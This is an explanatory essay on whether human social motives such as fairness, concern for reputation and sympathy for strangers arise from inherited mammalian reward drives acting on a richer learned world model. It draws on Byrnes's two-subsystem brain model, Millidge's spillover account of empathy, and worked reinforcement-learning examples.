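# Can inherited animal drives and a larger learned world model explain human social motives?

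## The question, and the two-part model of the brain behind it

Human social motives are people's desires about other people, such as the wish to be well thought of or to get a fair share, and concern for those who suffer. Other mammals also bond, play, compete for rank and care for their young, but some human motives seem to go beyond anything observed in animals. For example, a woman might read about a flood in a country she has never visited and send fifty dollars to the victims anonymously. Nobody she knows will hear of the gift, and the recipients cannot thank her, yet something in her brain makes the thought of giving more attractive than the thought of keeping the money.

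Researchers disagree about what that something is. On one view, she has the same basic rewards as other mammals, but they act on a far richer understanding of the world, including foreign countries, floods and the feelings of strangers. On the other view, the rewards themselves changed during human evolution.

### Reward, drive and desire

Both views take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself to make actions that led to high rewards more likely. The programmer writes a reward function to compute this number. For example, a chess program might receive 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In time it will favour positions with a safe king because they tend to lead to wins, even though the programmer didn't include king safety in the reward function.

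Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, applies these terms to the brain in *Social drives 1* (2025), and his model is the main framework for the debate. He uses "reward" to mean a signal inside the brain, so cheese is not a reward, although eating it triggers reward signals in a hungry mouse. An innate drive is a genetically specified circuit that produces such signals, pleasant or unpleasant, under certain conditions. He guesses that humans have dozens of these drives. A world model is the learned model a brain uses to predict what will happen, including what other people will think and feel. A learned desire is something in the world model that has come to seem good because reward followed it; his examples are world peace and a nap. Such a desire feels good in itself, but Byrnes holds that the brain unlearns it if it stops predicting reward.

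The woman's wish to help flood victims must be a learned desire, since no gene encodes the idea of a flood appeal. The dispute is over which rewards produced it.

### The Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem

Byrnes sorts the parts of the brain by whether they are useful before they have learned anything. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that the cortex, striatum, cerebellum and amygdala, with some smaller structures, at first send out signals that help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning. He calls these parts, which make up more than nine-tenths of the human brain by volume, the Learning Subsystem. The rest, chiefly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which works from birth. It runs reflexes such as vomiting and goosebumps, and it sends reward and other training signals to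 the Learning Subsystem. In *Two subsystems* (revised 2026), Byrnes uses this division to explain why a squirrel's cortex and a human's can run roughly similar learning algorithms but end up doing such different things. The squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts, while the human's might reward high social status.

A brain area can learn from scratch and still inherit a lot. Byrnes allows the genome to fix the learning rules, the large-scale wiring between areas and the speed at which each area learns. He also thinks the Steering Subsystem can change during life. For example, one circuit in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens as the animal wins fights and makes it more aggressive, which he compares to a counter that tallies victories. Comparisons between species therefore need care, because some differences between a human hypothalamus and a chimpanzee's could come from the lives the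 two led.

Because of this division, the genome cannot attach a reward directly to a learned concept. Suppose that mice that flee from hawks leave more offspring. The genome can build a detector for an expanding dark shape in the upper part of the visual field and connect it to a circuit for running away, and mice do have such a pathway in the brainstem. But it cannot connect that circuit to "hawk" in the visual cortex, because the cortex learns its own patterns from what the animal sees. Which neurons come to represent hawks, if any do, depends on the animal's history. Byrnes thinks this is why mammals have a second visual system, the superior colliculus in the brainstem, alongside the visual cortex. The problem is harder for ideas like debt or popularity, which have no simple visible sign. The genome cannot even directly create a desire for the abstract idea of having many descendants,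 though natural selection would strongly favour it.

People feel ashamed in front of their colleagues, so innate drives must somehow respond to learned ideas. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, writing in Asterisk, explains Byrnes's answer using the example of making a mistake in front of a scientist one admires. Nothing in the hypothalamus represents "scientist". Byrnes proposes that certain neurons in the Learning Subsystem, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the Steering Subsystem is about to do. Each assessor starts with inputs from many parts of the world model, keeps the ones that help it predict a particular signal (such as tears or goosebumps), and loses the others. Once trained, it reacts to just the thought of a situation, and the innate circuit can use that reaction as an input.

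The sight of a large spider can trigger an innate aversion. People don't learn to escape it by shutting their eyes, as they would if only the sight mattered. Byrnes explains this by saying that the belief that a spider is near also produces real punishment, through a learned prediction that feeds the innate circuit. He argues that the belief that a faraway friend is suffering can hurt by the same route. If he is right, distance alone would not stop an inherited drive from responding to flood victims abroad.

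A larger world model does not supply motives by itself. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026), Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing program that would make random moves forever if its reward function always returned zero. He concludes that every human desire, compassion as much as hunger, traces back to the Steering Subsystem. His *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024) sketches a circuit that might reward both compassion and being liked. His conclusion about desires is compatible with both views of human motives, because compassion could trace back to a drive that rats share or to one that arose after the human and chimpanzee lines split.

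### How much is unspecified at birth?

Others have arrived at similar models. In *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, Leopold and Averbeck (2022) describe the hypothalamus as a tutor and the telencephalon, the part of the forebrain that includes the cortex and striatum, as its student. Their most developed example is faces. Newborns already look towards faces, possibly because of circuits in the superior colliculus, and this gives the cortex the experience it needs. The patches of primate cortex that respond to faces seem to have genetically fixed locations, but they work normally only in animals that have seen faces. Marblestone finds Byrnes's theory persuasive but calls it "far from validated in its details".

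Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the two-part model, as Byrnes acknowledges. They hold that the cortex contains specialised machinery that evolution shaped for particular problems. Other critics compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would give the cortex useful skills before it has any experience. This matters for social motives because if evolution can build content into the cortex, a new human motive could be located there, and a comparison of hypothalamuses would miss it.

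Byrnes is confident that the cortex learns from scratch mostly because of how many facts he has explained by assuming it, which is hard for others to check. He also argues that the adult cerebellum holds about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and that a genome of less than one gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of each. If those connections are random at a small scale, the neurons downstream have to learn what the signals mean. This argument is good for the cerebellum but weaker for the cortex, where the genome might usefully bias connections without specifying each one.

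Evidence from infants is growing but hard to interpret. In *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026) scanned awake babies while they looked at pictures from twelve categories, and got usable data from 101 two-month-olds. Activity in the higher ventral visual cortex already grouped the pictures by category and separated animate things from inanimate ones, even after the researchers controlled for features such as size and colour. The correlation with a simple animate-inanimate scheme was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. So the cortex is well organised much earlier than babies' looking behaviour had suggested. But an artificial neural network grouped the pictures in a similar way, which indicates that these categories can be learned from the statistics of ordinary visual input alone, and two-month-olds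 have had plenty of it. Byrnes estimates that a three-month-old has been awake for four million seconds.

The amygdala is harder to fit into Byrnes's division. Mice avoid a chemical found in predator odour, and freeze when they smell it, without having to learn that it is dangerous. The review *The smell of fear* (2015) describes experiments in which Root and colleagues weakened this response by inhibiting the fibres that run from the olfactory bulb to the cortical amygdala. They also produced avoidance and freezing by directly activating neurons in the anterior cortical amygdala. *Embryonic transcription factor expression in mice predicts medial amygdala neuronal identity* (2017) links the genes active in precursor cells before birth to how the mature neurons respond to mating and predator cues. Both findings suggest that some amygdala circuits have a function before the animal learns anything.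 Byrnes allows for small exceptions of this sort, and a few would not refute his model. But they do mean that a search for new human reward circuits should include the amygdala as well as the hypothalamus and brainstem.

### Three motives, as means and as ends

People show concern for their reputation when they behave differently because someone is watching or may find out. An experimenter can measure the difference by offering the same choice in private and in front of an observer.

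Fairness has a standard formula, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999. For a person who receives *x* while someone else receives *y*, the value of the outcome is

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

α measures how much the person dislikes having less than the other, and β how much they dislike having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is at least zero, below 1 and no greater than α. Suppose one player proposes to keep eight of ten dollars and give the other two, and both get nothing if the other refuses. For a responder with α = 0.5, accepting is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1 and refusing is worth 0, so the responder turns down the two dollars. Generosity depends on β. If someone holds all ten dollars and may give some away, each dollar given closes the gap by two dollars, so a person whose β is above 0.5 will share equally and a person whose β is below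 0.5 will keep everything. An animal could have a positive α and a β of zero, in which case it would object to getting less than its neighbour but not to getting more.

The formula summarises choices but doesn't identify the reward behind them. A refusal might come from a dislike of inequality or from anger at the other player.

The best test of concern for distant strangers is whether people will make a sacrifice to help them with no prospect of repayment, thanks, a later meeting or an audience. Even anonymous donation is not a perfect example. Byrnes thinks that people enjoy imagining themselves as compassionate because others would admire it, and an anonymous donor can still imagine that admiration.

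Calculation can produce all three behaviours. A shopkeeper who gives correct change because cheated customers talk is using fairness as a means, and a better world model yields more of this conduct. Anyone who can foresee that generosity today brings partners next year has a reason to be generous in public, even with no drives beyond those for food, safety and comfort. Finding that humans are generous in public and chimpanzees are not would therefore prove little. Byrnes also excludes calculated conduct in *Two subsystems*, where acting ethically to win allies "doesn't count". He points to high-functioning sociopaths, who can say correctly what is honourable or just but are not moved by it. They have a full human world model, which suggests that understanding alone does not create the motive. However, this evidence rests partly on his acquaintance with a couple of them, and it does not rule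 out some difference in how they learned.

Anyone who traces human motives to old drives has to explain why people want these things for their own sake, and keep wanting them when they know that no reward of the original kind is coming. A learned desire counts as wanting something for its own sake for as long as it persists despite that knowledge.

### Three hypotheses and what they predict

Under the same-drives hypothesis, human social motives required no change in innate drives, only a richer world model and the upbringing and culture that feed it. There are two versions of the view that the rewards changed. Under the changed-settings hypothesis, humans have the same reward circuits as other mammals, but with altered strengths, triggers, receptor levels or timing. Under the new-circuit hypothesis, humans evolved reward circuits or connections that other apes lack. The answer matters to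 anyone who designs a brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence that learns and chooses by algorithms similar to the brain's, because its programmers will have to write its reward function. If the same-drives hypothesis is true, drives worked out in mice might give them most of what they need to build an AGI that cares about people. If it is false, a faithful copy of those drives could lack the most important part of what they need.

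Watching what people do will not settle the question. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out a reward function from an agent's behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell found that many reward functions fit the same behaviour, even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation and knows that this behaviour is optimal. A reward of zero everywhere always fits, because it makes every course of action equally good. Similarly, the flood donor's gift fits a reward for strangers' relief, for imagined admiration or for getting rid of a guilty thought.

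Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that an observer can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, by watching it act on the same reward in sufficiently different environments. Their proof covers agents that pick better options more often without always picking the best. Experiments that remove the audience or the chance of repayment change the environment in this sense. But the observer must know what the agent expects its actions to lead to. With animals this is often uncertain, so researchers also need other kinds of evidence. For example, a chimpanzee that doesn't help another may lack the drive to help, or may not understand that the other needs help.

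| Hypothesis | Apes | Infants and children | Anatomy | Simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same drives | Motives differ from human ones only as far as understanding and upbringing do | Each motive follows the ideas and experience it needs, and varies with upbringing | Reward circuits match those of other apes | Animal rewards, a rich world model and a social upbringing produce lasting human-like motives |
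| Changed settings | The same motives, but weaker or confined to kin and friends | Biases of unusual strength or timing appear before much teaching | Same cell types and connections, with different receptor levels, cell numbers or timing | Animal rewards fail until someone adjusts their strengths or triggers |
| New circuit | No such motive, even in apes that understand the situation | The motive develops on a similar schedule in every society | A cell type or connection that other apes lack | Only an added reward term works |

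None of these predictions is decisive alone, and the answer may differ from one motive to another. Late development is weak evidence of learning, since sexual desire appears at puberty and few people would say it is taught. A simulation can fail because its world model is too poor, regardless of its rewards. Anatomy offers the most direct test, but current methods could miss a small change in wiring, and a difference found in the hypothalamus might affect appetite or body temperature rather than social behavior.

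## Whether learning can turn old rewards into lasting new motives

The same-drives hypothesis has to explain how a brain that gets reward only from things like food, warmth and safety comes to want something else, and why it goes on wanting it. The first part is easy to explain, since a child whose grandmother gives her sweets will soon be glad to see her grandmother. It is harder to explain why she would still be glad long after the sweets stop, because her brain would also learn that her grandmother no longer brings them.

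Theorists have proposed two solutions to this difficulty. Some argue that the value a brain learns for its own experiences extends to similar experiences of other people, an effect we can call "spillover". Others argue that people go on giving each other the old rewards throughout life, which keeps reinforcing the desire for company or approval.

### From one's own happiness to other people's

Beren Millidge's *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023) gives the boldest version of the spillover argument. In his account, the world model describes each situation with the activity of a huge number of neurons, while the reward signal is one number or a few. The brain must learn which descriptions go with which rewards, but it cannot try every situation first. So it fits a "reward model" to situations it has experienced and uses that to estimate the value of others, including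 ones it only imagines.

A good world model represents similar things in similar ways. If it uses one concept of eating for everyone, its representations of "I am eating chocolate" and "my friend is eating chocolate" will overlap. A reward model that assigns similar values to similar representations will therefore assign some value to the friend eating chocolate, even if the underlying reward function is entirely selfish. Millidge calls this proto-empathy. He thinks a brain could avoid it only by learning every concept twice, once for itself and once for everyone else, which would take at least twice the storage and experience.

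The theory predicts that empathy comes in degrees and is strongest towards those who most resemble oneself. Millidge argues that both predictions hold, because people empathise more with their own group than with outsiders, and more with species closely related to humans. He also suggests that empathy may grow with the capacity of the world model and the reward model. If so, human concern for strangers could be a by-product of a large cortex. This would be the purest form of the same-drives hypothesis. But he adds that a more powerful reward model may also make finer distinctions, an important qualification to his suggestion.

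Cecilia Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, writes about a simpler effect, in which one person's emotion sets off a similar emotion in another. In *Empathy is not in our genes*, Heyes (2018) divides empathy into an automatic process that produces the matching feeling (Empathy1) and a slower, controlled process by which people interpret the feeling and choose what to do about it (Empathy2). She argues that people and other animals acquire Empathy1 through ordinary associative learning, whereas many researchers take it to be an inherited mechanism.

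A baby who cries hears the sound of crying while she feels distressed, so she comes to link the sound with the feeling. She can't see her own face as others see it, so she must learn to link facial expressions with feelings in another way. Heyes points to caregivers, who imitate babies' expressions, and to events that make several people feel the same thing at once, such as a missed goal at a football match. In the studies she cites, Western infants spent about 65% of their waking hours face to face with a caregiver. Matching expressions occurred about once a minute, and 79% of the matches came from the caregiver copying the baby.

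Newborns tend to cry when they hear another newborn cry. Psychologists have often treated this as a sign of inborn empathy, but it could also come from an association that newborns learn from hearing themselves cry. Both theories can explain why newborns respond less to white noise of the same loudness, computer-made cries, and the cries of an infant chimpanzee. Heyes puts more weight on the finding that they also respond less to the cries of older infants, which sound different from their own. A learned association would explain this, but it isn't obvious why an inherited concern for others would exclude older babies. One experiment also found that newborns cried most at recordings of themselves. Another found the opposite, which Heyes attributes to novelty, since those babies had heard their own cries only thirty seconds earlier. She may be right, but with one result in each direction,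 the comparison is weak evidence.

An experiment with a robot baby shows that association can, in principle, link another's facial expressions to one's own internal states. A human caregiver imitated the robot's expressions, and the robot linked each expression it saw to its internal state at that moment. After training, it responded to laughter, smiles and frowns with matching expressions and states. However, it used stored information to sort the caregiver's expressions, so it did not have to learn to recognise them from scratch.

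Even if Heyes is right, matching another person's emotion is not the same as being concerned for them. A man who catches a stranger's distress can relieve his own by helping her or by leaving the room. Heyes allows that the controlled responses of Empathy2 may help or harm the other person. She also expects people to unlearn the matching when their experience changes, as adults have in laboratory conditioning.

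### Why the learning should undo itself

Millidge describes spillover as a mistake by the reward model. In a comment on Millidge's essay, Byrnes objected that learning algorithms should remove such mistakes. If someone watches a friend eat chocolate and expects a reward, none arrives, so the brain receives an error signal. After enough of these signals, the expectation should vanish.

Byrnes, in *Against empathy-by-default* (2024), develops the point with tofu and feta, which look alike and which people eat with a fork. A child who loves tofu may be pleased the first time she sees feta, but only until she tastes it or someone tells her what it is. Adults form their opinions of the two foods independently. Byrnes argues that eating tofu and watching a friend eat it are just as easy to tell apart, since only eating it involves taste or reduces hunger. He says this kind of spillover "doesn't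 even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime".

A small example makes the argument exact. Suppose a world model describes every event with three features, "happiness", "self" and "other", each of which is 1 if present and 0 if absent. The list of features is x. The learner gives each feature a weight, w, and predicts a value V by adding up the weights of the features present. It then receives the actual reward r and adjusts the weights by the rule

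w ← w + α(r − V)x

where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The term r − V is the prediction error. Because the rule multiplies it by x, only the features present in the event change.

All the weights start at zero, and at first the learner experiences only its own happiness, which brings a reward of 1. The features "happiness" and "self" always occur together, so their weights rise equally, to 1/2 each. The predicted value of the learner's own happiness, V(self), is then 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Another person's happiness has the features "happiness" and "other", and the weight of "other" is still 0, so V(other) = 1/2 + 0 = 1/2. In this example of Millidge's proto-empathy, the learner values another person's happiness half as much as its own, although that happiness has never brought it any reward.

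The learner now begins to see other people happy as well, but gets no reward from it. The first time, the prediction error is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which lowers the weights of "happiness" and "other". The learner then slightly undervalues its own happiness too, so the next time it is happy, the error is positive and raises "happiness" and "self". The weights stop changing when both predictions are right, with "happiness" plus "self" equal to 1 and "happiness" plus "other", which is V(other), equal to 0. Every update changes "happiness" by the same amount as one of the other two, so its weight always equals the sum of theirs. The final weights are therefore 1/3 for "happiness", 2/3 for "self" and −1/3 for "other". If α is 0.1 and the two kinds of event alternate, V(other) drops from 0.5 to just under 0.1 in ten rounds.

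The negative weight on "other" applies to everyone, including people the learner has never met. Flood victims abroad would get no spillover even the first time, because the learner has already found, with its neighbours, that other people's happiness brings it no reward.

Changing the learner's experience or its features changes the result:

| What the learner experiences | "Happiness" | "Self" | "Other" | V(self) | V(other) |
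|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only its own happiness | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Others' happiness too, with no reward | 0.33 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Others' happiness too, with an average reward of 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.57 | −0.13 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Both equally often, no reward from others', and no "self" or "other" features | 0.50 | none | none | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Suppose cheerful people share their food, so that another person's happiness brings the learner an average reward of 0.3. V(other) then settles at 0.3 and stays there as long as the sharing continues. If the sharing stops, the same rule lowers V(other) to zero. Such a learner values other people's happiness only for the reward it brings.

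Spillover survives in a learner that cannot tell itself from others, because the learning rule has no feature it could use to treat the two differently. This is a problem for the same-drives hypothesis. If sympathy arose this way, the least intelligent animals should have the most of it, and a richer world model should weaken it.

The three-feature example makes the correction look a little too easy. With a fourth feature for pain, which is worth −1 to the sufferer and 0 to an onlooker, no set of weights gives the right values. The learner needs a higher weight on "self" than on "other" to value its own happiness above other people's, but a lower one to mind its own pain more than theirs. If all four kinds of event are equally common, it ends up valuing everyone's happiness, including its own, at about 0.5 and everyone's pain at about −0.5. It can learn the right values only if it also has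 features for combinations, such as "my pain".

Millidge's point about the extra work of learning everything twice has some merit here, because a brain with few features that combine a sensation with whose it is would keep some spillover. But this probably doesn't make his theory work for humans. People easily tell their own toothache from somebody else's, so their brains must represent that combination somehow, and the reward model needs to use it only where the rewards differ.

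Millidge accepts much of the objection. In reply to Byrnes, he wrote that people often do lose empathy with age and experience. Where they keep it, he suggested, the brain may pass the signal to another region that distinguishes friends from enemies. That region could then return a positive or negative reward, which would produce shared happiness with a friend or pleasure at an enemy's misfortune. Byrnes also thinks that some such mechanism exists and wants to know exactly how it works. He grants that the overlap in the world model is permanent, because thinking about a friend's happiness and being happy oneself both use the concept of happiness. He thinks an evolved circuit may use that overlap. The two therefore disagree less than their titles suggest, and both now rely on something besides spillover to sustain the motive.

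Bodily reactions may be an exception. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach, and he gives a good reason why learning might not remove this reaction. If a flash at the edge of one's vision comes before a blow 2% of the time, it is still worth tensing every time, because fifty needless cringes do less harm than one serious injury. The brain should therefore learn very little from a false alarm. He also guesses that the brain uses about ten thousand times as many neurons to judge whether a thought is good or bad as to judge whether to cringe, which would make the cringe much cruder. A lasting cringe could give people some reason to prevent injuries to others, but it would give them just as much reason to look away.

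### Rewards that other people keep supplying

In *Growing a social brain*, Atzil, Gao and colleagues (2018) explain social motives without spillover, because in their theory other people matter to the infant's own body from the start. The theory centers on allostasis, the continual adjustment of the body's internal state that an animal needs to survive, grow and reproduce. A newborn cannot manage this alone, so somebody has to feed her, keep her warm and calm her down, and each of these brings relief. She learns that a certain face, voice and smell come before the relief, combines them into a concept of "mommy", and begins to want that person near. Humans would then not need to inherit a desire for company, because infants' helplessness would be enough for them to learn it.

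Atzil and colleagues suggest that other mammals connect allostasis only with things that affect the body directly, such as food or pain. In their account, humans can also connect it with abstractions such as money, pride and god, because the human cortex has much larger association areas, which combine information from different senses. Culture teaches people which abstractions to connect. This is a full statement of the same-drives hypothesis, since it combines an inherited need with a larger world model and explains how upbringing links them.

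Atzil and colleagues' evidence is less direct than their theory requires. The brain networks that people use in social tasks overlap with those that regulate the body. Newborns lack the adult form of these networks, and one of them does not become synchronised until about six months, but Atzil and colleagues concede that an innate circuit can mature late. The networks are also mostly cortical, whereas Byrnes would look for a social drive in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Daughters of inattentive mother rats become attentive mothers if attentive foster mothers raise them. This shows that experience can alter how strongly a rat cares for pups, which is compatible with an innate drive to care for them.

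Other theories treat more of infant attachment as innate. *Rodent models of early adversity* recounts that John Bowlby, who founded attachment theory, held that forming a bond with a caregiver is itself an innate drive. *Attachment, behavior problems and interventions* describes a compromise, the Learning Theory of Attachment, in which conditioning shapes an innate attachment system. A caregiver's support lowers the stress hormone cortisol and is thought to raise the hormone oxytocin, which activates the reward system. Infant monkeys also become attached to caregivers that offer contact comfort. If touch is rewarding in itself, a baby gets a specifically social reward before she learns who feeds her. That would still fit the same-drives hypothesis if other mammals have this reward too, but it would mean that helplessness alone is not enough to explain attachment.

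The bigger difficulty is what happens when the child grows up. Atzil and colleagues describe learning with the equation

μ₁ = μ₀ + τ(x − μ₀)

in which μ₀ is the brain's prediction, x is what its senses report, μ₁ is the revised prediction and τ is the weight it gives to the error. This has the same form as the rule in the worked example, so the same correction applies. A grown woman can feed and warm herself, and if her mother no longer provides relief, the expectation of relief should decline.

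The expectation of relief might decline slowly. In the theory, τ is smaller when a prediction is more certain, and a child has years to become certain of her mother. If τ were 0.01, it would take about 69 encounters without relief to halve the expectation. That could explain a bond that lasts for months, but it is a less convincing explanation for one that lasts forty years.

Atzil and colleagues answer that adults continue to regulate one another's bodies. They cite evidence from rodents, apes and humans that company affects stress hormones and the immune system in adults. If so, the reward never stops and there is no error to correct. But this leaves open why a friend's presence should calm an adult who doesn't need feeding. The calm may come from expecting practical help, in which case it should disappear when no help is likely. If the body instead responds directly to company, then company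 is an innate reward.

### The cost of surprising people

A later theory from the same circle better answers the problem of persistence. In *The sense of should*, Theriault, Young and Barrett (2021) try to explain why people feel obliged to do what others expect, even when they are not seeking praise or any other reward. They assume that the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report, that processing errors in these predictions uses energy, and that animals avoid wasting energy.

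Their example has two people, Amelia and Bob. Bob expects Amelia to behave in a certain way. If she does something else, he learns from the surprise and revises his model of her, and his own behaviour may then change in ways that she can't foresee. So she now makes errors in predicting Bob. The chain reduces to

Amelia's prediction error ∝ |what Amelia does − what Bob expects her to do|

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Amelia can keep Bob predictable, and save herself the cost of learning about him all over again, by doing what he expects. With experience she becomes anxious at the mere thought of violating expectations, and this anxiety is the sense of should.

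The theory has an advantage over spillover because a better world model strengthens the motive. Amelia can only conform to expectations she can work out. Theriault and colleagues see a simple version in pigtail macaques, where a monkey that would probably lose a fight bares its teeth to signal submission and gives up contested resources, which keeps its relations with the stronger animal predictable. Humans can infer much subtler expectations. Theriault's group suggests that once memory and inference are good enough, conforming is beneficial on average, and that humans may have passed this point without any new social drive. Other people also remain hard to predict throughout life, so the lesson continues to apply.

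The energy saving may be too small to matter. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest, compared with about 9% in chimpanzees and 5% in rats, and signalling between neurons accounts for most of this. But Theriault and colleagues acknowledge that engaging in a mental task hardly raises the brain's consumption, so one awkward conversation can't use much of Amelia's energy. In practice the theory depends on unpredictability being unpleasant, rather than on the energy it uses. Yet prediction error isn't always unpleasant, as jokes and surprise presents show. Theriault and colleagues say that context determines how people interpret the arousal, but they don't explain how.

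The theory does not fully explain behavior in economic games. In a one-shot trust game, an investor can give money to a trustee, the amount is multiplied, and the trustee can return as much or as little as he likes without reprisal. Chang and colleagues found that trustees generally returned what they thought the investor expected, and explained this by guilt. Theriault and colleagues note that the guilt formula is equivalent to their own, but they also argue that tightly controlled games remove most of the uncertainty that makes conforming worthwhile. The trustee therefore has almost nothing to gain by conforming in the game, and must be acting on an anxiety he acquired elsewhere. Byrnes's objection applies here too, because a brain that can learn that unmet expectations cause trouble could also learn that they cause none when the two players will never deal with each other again.

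The sense of should also applies to any expectation, including an expectation that one will hurt somebody. It could support fair division in a society that expects it. It explains less about the anonymous flood donor, because nobody expects the donor to give and nobody would be surprised if they didn't. Theriault and colleagues deliberately leave aside moral obligations that rest on a person's own values, and the donor's motive may be one of those.

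### Does kindness go on paying?

The dispute over persistence was sharpest in the comments on *Against empathy-by-default*. One commenter argued that kindness brings good results in almost every environment people live in. Kind people tend to receive kindness back, so a brain that values kindness is predicting correctly, and no prediction error arises to remove that value. A kind person is therefore like the learner in the worked example who receives 0.3.

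Byrnes replied that people readily drop the lessons of childhood once their circumstances change. When he was a boy, driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him, yet he started without a second thought when he was old enough. Children have a selfish interest in their parents' health, but it ends when they can support themselves. He added that adolescents are notorious for not caring about their parents' well-being even while they still depend on them. People also don't extend such lessons indiscriminately from one person to another. He called his parents "mom and dad" but didn't start calling everyone else that.

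The commenter answered that a young adult's world is still similar enough to a child's for kindness to be rewarded, and that many psychopaths learned their behaviour in abusive homes, where kindness was not rewarded. But the commenter conceded that the process would probably need some innate help to get started, such as a reward from smiles or an instinct to care for infants. Byrnes's underlying worry was that someone who is kind only because it is rewarded may turn on others as soon as the rewards stop, which is why people are wary of anyone like that. For learned kindness to be dependable, the brain would have to carry the habit over into situations where it is no longer rewarded. Byrnes sees no sign that brains over-generalise so badly, and points out that people do not wear winter coats in the tropics.

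The update rule partly supports Byrnes. Suppose that kind acts bring a reward of 0.3 when somebody sees them and nothing when nobody does. A learner with the features "kindness" and "seen" ends up with a weight of 0 on "kindness" and 0.3 on "seen", so it comes to value having an audience. In real life, the return on a kindness may arrive years later and from a different person, and few acts are certain to remain secret, so a learner might take a very long time to separate kindness from being seen. This leaves more room for learned decency in everyday life than Byrnes's examples suggest. Learning is less able to explain the anonymous donor, because she can use her world model to predict, without a long run of trials, that her gift will bring nothing back, much as a child can be disappointed in feta before tasting it.

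Another commenter proposed that people turn useful rules into moral ones. In a society with working laws, most people discover that violence and theft do not benefit them. They then come to think of these acts as wrong as well as imprudent, and keep believing this when the incentives change. Byrnes objected that this doesn't happen with other useful rules. Wearing shoes that fit and using a bookmark are nearly always good ideas, but nobody regards them as moral duties, and people abandon them without hesitation when they have a reason to.

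The commenter then narrowed the claim to behaviour that people have learned from others to see in moral terms. That may well be right, but moral teaching depends on motives the child already has. A child who did not care what her parents or friends thought of her would learn from their praise only which acts earn praise. Byrnes concludes that people have an innate drive to be liked and admired by those they admire. A defender of the same-drives hypothesis could instead trace the child's concern to the food and comfort that approving adults give her, but would then have to explain why the concern persists once she can get these for herself.

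### What could make the motives last

Millidge would have to add a mechanism that recognises when a thought is about another person's feelings and treats it differently. Byrnes suggested in 2023 that the brain might detect such thoughts and not send an error signal. It could also send a reward, as in Millidge's proposal about friends and enemies. Either way, the genome would have to specify the mechanism, and the lasting motive would come from that mechanism acting on the spillover.

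Heyes's account still needs to explain what makes a person who has caught someone's distress want to help instead of escaping. It also depends on people regularly feeling the same thing together, because otherwise the match between one person's feelings and another's could fade or even reverse.

Atzil and colleagues need to explain why company still soothes adults who can look after themselves. They also need to explain how valuing a person's presence leads to valuing that person's happiness, since a hungry baby benefits as much from a sad mother as from a cheerful one if both feed it. Theriault and colleagues have the least trouble explaining why social motives persist, but they need a further source of motivation for good deeds that nobody expects or will discover.

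The extra pieces could be very old. If mice and people share a circuit that rewards sympathy, then human drives did not have to change, and the same-drives hypothesis could be true even though learning from food, warmth and safety is not enough. Evolution could also have adjusted old pieces. *Cecelia Heyes, Cognitive Gadgets*, a review of Heyes's book on how culture shapes the mind, describes human infants as predisposed to attend to faces and emotional expressions, and humans as unique among primates in their tolerance of juveniles and their emotional engagement with them. If that tolerance is innate, then even a theory that empathy is learned may depend on an old drive that evolution has adjusted.

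## How one inherited circuit might produce sympathy and concern for reputation

Byrnes and Millidge agree that people need some special brain mechanism to keep caring about others' happiness after learning that it brings them no food or warmth. Byrnes sketched one in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* and revised it in a May 2026 preprint. He suggests that a single innate circuit rewards people both for a friend's happiness and for a friend's good opinion of them.

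Any such circuit has to respond to learned ideas, which the genome cannot wire to the hypothalamus in advance. For example, a woman who hears from Jun that Xiu finds her attractive would feel quite differently if Jun had named Fang, although the two sentences sound almost the same. Byrnes calls this the symbol grounding problem. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (revised 2025), he concedes that if the problem had no solution, he would have to abandon his whole two-part model of the brain.

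### How the brainstem could detect another person's feelings

Nearly all animals behave differently towards members of their own species (conspecifics), for example by mating with them, fighting them or huddling against them. Byrnes infers that animals have innate detectors for conspecifics. In humans, these might respond to faces, voices, touch or gait. They would be crude, like a spider detector that also responds to centipedes. Any of them can turn on a signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem that Byrnes first called the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. In 2026 he renamed it the "social attention reflex" because he had come to see it as fast and involuntary, like a startle.

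The flag can also turn on when nobody is there, because a Thought Assessor learns to predict it from cues like a friend's name. So thinking of a friend in another country has some of the effect of seeing her.

The brain also needs something that recognises feelings. Byrnes proposes assessors that take their inputs from learned concepts of bodily feeling. When a girl burns her hand, her brainstem produces displeasure while her cortex activates its concept of pain, and an assessor learns to connect the two. But when she reads a novel about a man in a rage, her concept of rage is active, though she may feel only mild anger or none. Learning from such moments would weaken the connection between concept and feeling, so Byrnes supposes that the brainstem sets the assessor's learning rate to zero whenever she is not attending to her own body.

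Now the girl sees her friend Zoe crying. The flag comes on, drawing her attention to Zoe and, for a fraction of a second, away from the sensations of her own body. Her concepts of feeling no longer have to match how she feels, so they settle on what fits her other thoughts, which are about Zoe. She has learned that tears go with sadness, so her concept of sadness becomes active and the displeasure assessor fires. Because the flag is on, the brainstem can treat this signal as information about Zoe. Byrnes calls the event a "transient empathetic simulation", though he admits that this may be too grand a name for a learned association between Zoe's tears and a feeling.

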